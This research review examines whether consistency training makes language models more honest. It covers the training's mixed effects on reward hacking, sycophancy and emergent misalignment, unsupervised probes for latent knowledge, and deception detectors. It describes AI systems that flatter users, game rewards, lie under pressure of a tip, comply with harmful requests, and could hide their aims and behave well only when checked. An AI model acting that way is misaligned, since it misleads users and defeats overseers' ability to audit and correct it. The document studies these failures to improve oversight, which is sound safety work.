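Consistency training mostly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it increased sycophancy in three quarters of the runs. Much of the success against reward hacking came from the two methods that use pairs of prompts, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. Judging by the run counts, the other five methods together reduced it in only about 53% of runs.

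### Why the effects differ

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident, and 60% of the confident answers and 20% of the rest are sycophantic, which makes 40% overall. If the method samples three answers and keeps a confident one whenever there is one, it keeps a confident answer seven times out of eight. The new training data is then 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 55% sycophantic.

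In the experiments, however, the scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, and training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as much as training on one chosen from several.

Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effect to a distribution shift. The answers a method generates differ as a group from the model's usual answers, for example in style, and training on them changes the model regardless of which ones the method selects. As a check, they trained models on one answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. This lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8.

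The same check lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points, whereas self-confidence raised it by 4.2 and self-refinement by 7.8. A distribution shift can explain the improvements better than it explains the rise in sycophancy, which seems to require selecting or revising the answers. This conclusion is uncertain, because only multi-view consistency had a statistically significant difference from the check.

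Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is stable. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. They report that the answers of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model's answers under different conditions.

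The increase in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. It averaged 19.8 points for Llama models trained only to predict text, but −0.2 for versions already trained to follow instructions. The effect may therefore be small in a finished chatbot. However, average compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The largest models showed less emergent misalignment and more reward hacking, but Africa and Mani ran each of those conditions only once.

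Other researchers have reduced sycophancy with the same two methods that compare pairs of prompts. Africa and Mani explain that those studies started with ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were usually honest, so copying those answers helped. Africa and Mani's own models were already sycophantic, so the copied answers often contained the fault. This is plausible, but in their example the neutral prompt asks for a calculation and offers no opinion to agree with. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also reports less sycophancy, and concludes that the method works only when the consistency target matches the structure of the failure.

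### Does this apply to a coherence penalty?

None of the seven methods penalises incoherent probabilities. Five train on generated answers without comparing credences in related claims. Bias-augmented and activation training come closest because, like Dragonevskiy's penalty across question formats, they make a model respond the same way to two versions of a question. But they keep the response to the neutral prompt fixed and change only the other, while his penalty changes both responses.

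A coherence penalty could fail to penalize sycophancy at all if it applied only within a single context. Suppose a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. A sycophantic model gives 0.9 to that claim and 0.1 to its negation, which is coherent. If another user suggests the correct answer, 6, the model gives 0.9 to that. The two answers can't both be right, but their credences add up to 1.8, so a penalty applied across conversations would penalize them. Training with that penalty could reduce both to 0.5, which would end the sycophancy without making the model report that the answer is 6, even if it could easily work that out.

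The experiments are therefore good evidence that agreement between a model's answers can reinforce a fault, but they don't establish whether a coherence penalty would help or hurt, or by how much.

### Finding beliefs through consistency alone

If true beliefs fit together in a way that other things don't, researchers could use consistency to find out what a model believes even when its answers are dishonest. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's internal state each time. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads internal states, then turned the two states into numbers p⁺ and p⁻. They trained the probe to minimise

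[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise the probe could make the first term zero by outputting 0.5 every time. The probe is trained without being given the correct answers, yet on ten sets of language tasks it did better than asking the model directly.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that many features besides truth satisfy the same conditions. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a country, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has learned nothing about the right answers, but it gets a perfect score because the two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0. A probe that always outputs the opposite of the truth also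 gets a perfect score.

Their experiments confirmed that this can happen. Such methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's internal states, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, required more than consistency between a claim and its negation. Their method searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that has no contradictions and lets the model predict each label from all the others. On small training sets, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. This is a considerable success for consistency, but it depends on the model already being good at recognizing which examples belong together.

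Wen and colleagues showed this with a task designed to make the method fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. Consistency may also be weak evidence of accuracy. In another of their tasks, human annotators guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing.

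Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on harder cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The methods included contrast-consistent search and a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less computation. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

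The researchers also tested the methods on whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgements as to the maths, though only the maths had right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because people need these methods most when they have no correct answers to check against.

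A coherence penalty leaves the same ambiguity. If a model answered every question with what a particular audience wants to hear, its penalty would be zero as long as that audience's opinions were coherent.

### Would a more consistent model be more strategic?

The most serious worry is that consistency training could make a dishonest model better at planning its dishonesty. Pres and colleagues raise this worry about their own proposal, which covers a model's descriptions of itself as well as its answers about the world. Learning one general account of what it is and what it tends to do may be more efficient for a model than learning thousands of separate facts about how it behaves in different situations. The model could then apply what it has read about how developers train and test AI systems to its own situation. If it had bad aims, it could behave well whenever it expected to be checked.

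Pres and colleagues reply that consistent models should be easier to oversee. Auditors now have to ask many trick questions to look for deception, whereas a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. They note that researchers have already recorded at least one case of models reporting their own misalignment. Training on more questions also gives a deceptive model more answers to keep consistent.

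This reply works best when developers can observe a model's bad behaviour, because they can then compare it with the model's description of itself. It is much weaker when a model is honest during tests and lies when nobody is checking, because the model can describe itself as honest and everything the auditor sees will match. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency between behaviour and explanations doesn't guarantee honesty, and that people are easily persuaded by explanations that merely sound plausible.

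How much the worry matters depends on what the training covers. Penalising incoherent probabilities of rain gives a model little reason to learn about itself, while training it to predict its own refusals gives it a direct reason. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims to pursue them later, so their results cannot settle the question. They think consistency training tends to strengthen coherent kinds of misbehaviour, and they expect scheming to be one of these.

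### Unseen wordings and untrained relations

A model might learn to give matching answers only to the forms of question that appeared in its training. The simplest way to detect this is to change the wording. Dragonevskiy's Russian training questions marked every negation with a phrase meaning "it is not the case that". He later tested his Phi-3.5 models on questions that used "it is false that" instead.

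| Median arbitrage profit on negations | Familiar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, facts only | 0.086 | 0.126 |
| Phi-3.5, with Brier term and penalty | 0.000008 | 0.0052 |

With the new wording, a typical pair of credences from the penalised models still added up to within about 0.01 of 1, so the models had learned something more general than a response to one phrase. The error had been almost zero with the original wording, however, which suggests that part of the effect was specific to that phrase.

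Dragonevskiy tested only one new phrase in otherwise familiar questions, not ordinary text. He couldn't repeat the test on the penalised Qwen models from his main experiment because he no longer had them. He did test Qwen models trained with the Brier term alone, and their profit was nearly the same for both wordings, at 0.118 and 0.128.

Dragonevskiy also ran a harder test on logical relations that the penalty didn't cover, unlike the negations and question formats he penalised. On comparisons such as "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and "A is older than C", the average profit was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts only, and 0.0015 after training with the Brier term and the penalty. All ten runs showed the improvement over facts-only training. On conjunctions, which he tested in the earlier experiment without the Brier term, the penalised models averaged 0.069,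 almost the same as the original model's 0.070.

Uninformative answers can also pass both of these checks, so a low profit is weak evidence of honesty unless accuracy holds up. In the ten runs with the Brier term, accuracy did hold up on average. But a model that passes on coherence and accuracy may still be dishonest on questions where it has something to gain, which these tests don't include.

### Comparing answers with internal states

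Researchers can also check whether a model's answers match what its internal states indicate. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that in twelve open models, the same small group of components is active when the model agrees with a user's false claim and when it lies. These components detect that the statement is false, but the model agrees anyway. Probes trained to detect sycophancy also detected lying, and they kept working after further training made a model less sycophantic.

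A developer could test whether a coherence penalty makes a model more honest by training a probe before applying the penalty, then checking whether the model's answers agree with the probe more often afterwards. If the answers become more consistent but agree with the probe no more than before, the gain is probably superficial. Dragonevskiy examined his models' answers but not their internal states, so we can't tell from his experiments whether gains in consistency are superficial.

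The problem with contrast-consistent search was that a probe is only as useful as the feature it detects. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that it is an open empirical question whether models have any single mechanism that operates whenever they deceive. The paper gives the extreme case of a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Its answers could be deceptive, but there would be no internal process for a probe to read.

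### What a model does when a lie would pay

The most direct test gives a model a reason to lie about something it demonstrably knows. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran such tests on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. It would correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, but might give a different answer if the user offered a $200 tip for the answer they wanted. In an earlier experiment on the same model, copying its internal state from a neutral prompt into its processing of a pressured one raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggests that it still had the right answer available.

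Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent and test training methods, and collected proposals from human researchers. The best AI method and the best human proposal for reducing lying under pressure both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The AI method closed 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The leading method also did better than the original model on a test that the agents had never seen.

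This is the strongest evidence that a form of consistency training can make a model more honest, but the method also used lists of facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, to build pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one. Without such pairs, it might have learned to contradict users or ignore their instructions.

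High scores could also be misleading. The researchers ran longer audits in which another AI model tried to draw out deception over several turns, where lower scores are better. One of the weakest methods scored 8.1, one from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method despite its higher benchmark scores. In a separate experiment on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the agents tried to improve the score on only one benchmark. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it widened the gap on a third by 12%. One human proposal also includes a check that the model doesn't become vaguer, because a model that stops stating its beliefs can avoid lying without being any more honest.

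Chen and colleagues trained on written answers, so a coherence penalty on probabilities still needs to be tested separately. A researcher could ask a model for a probability when nothing is at stake, and again when the user offers a reward for a high number. Suppose the model answers 0.4 the first time and 0.9 the second. A penalty on the difference would fall to zero if the model learned to answer 0.9 both times, and anyone who measured only the difference would conclude that it had stopped lying. To rule this out, the researcher would have to check that the model still answered 0.4 when nothing was at stake.
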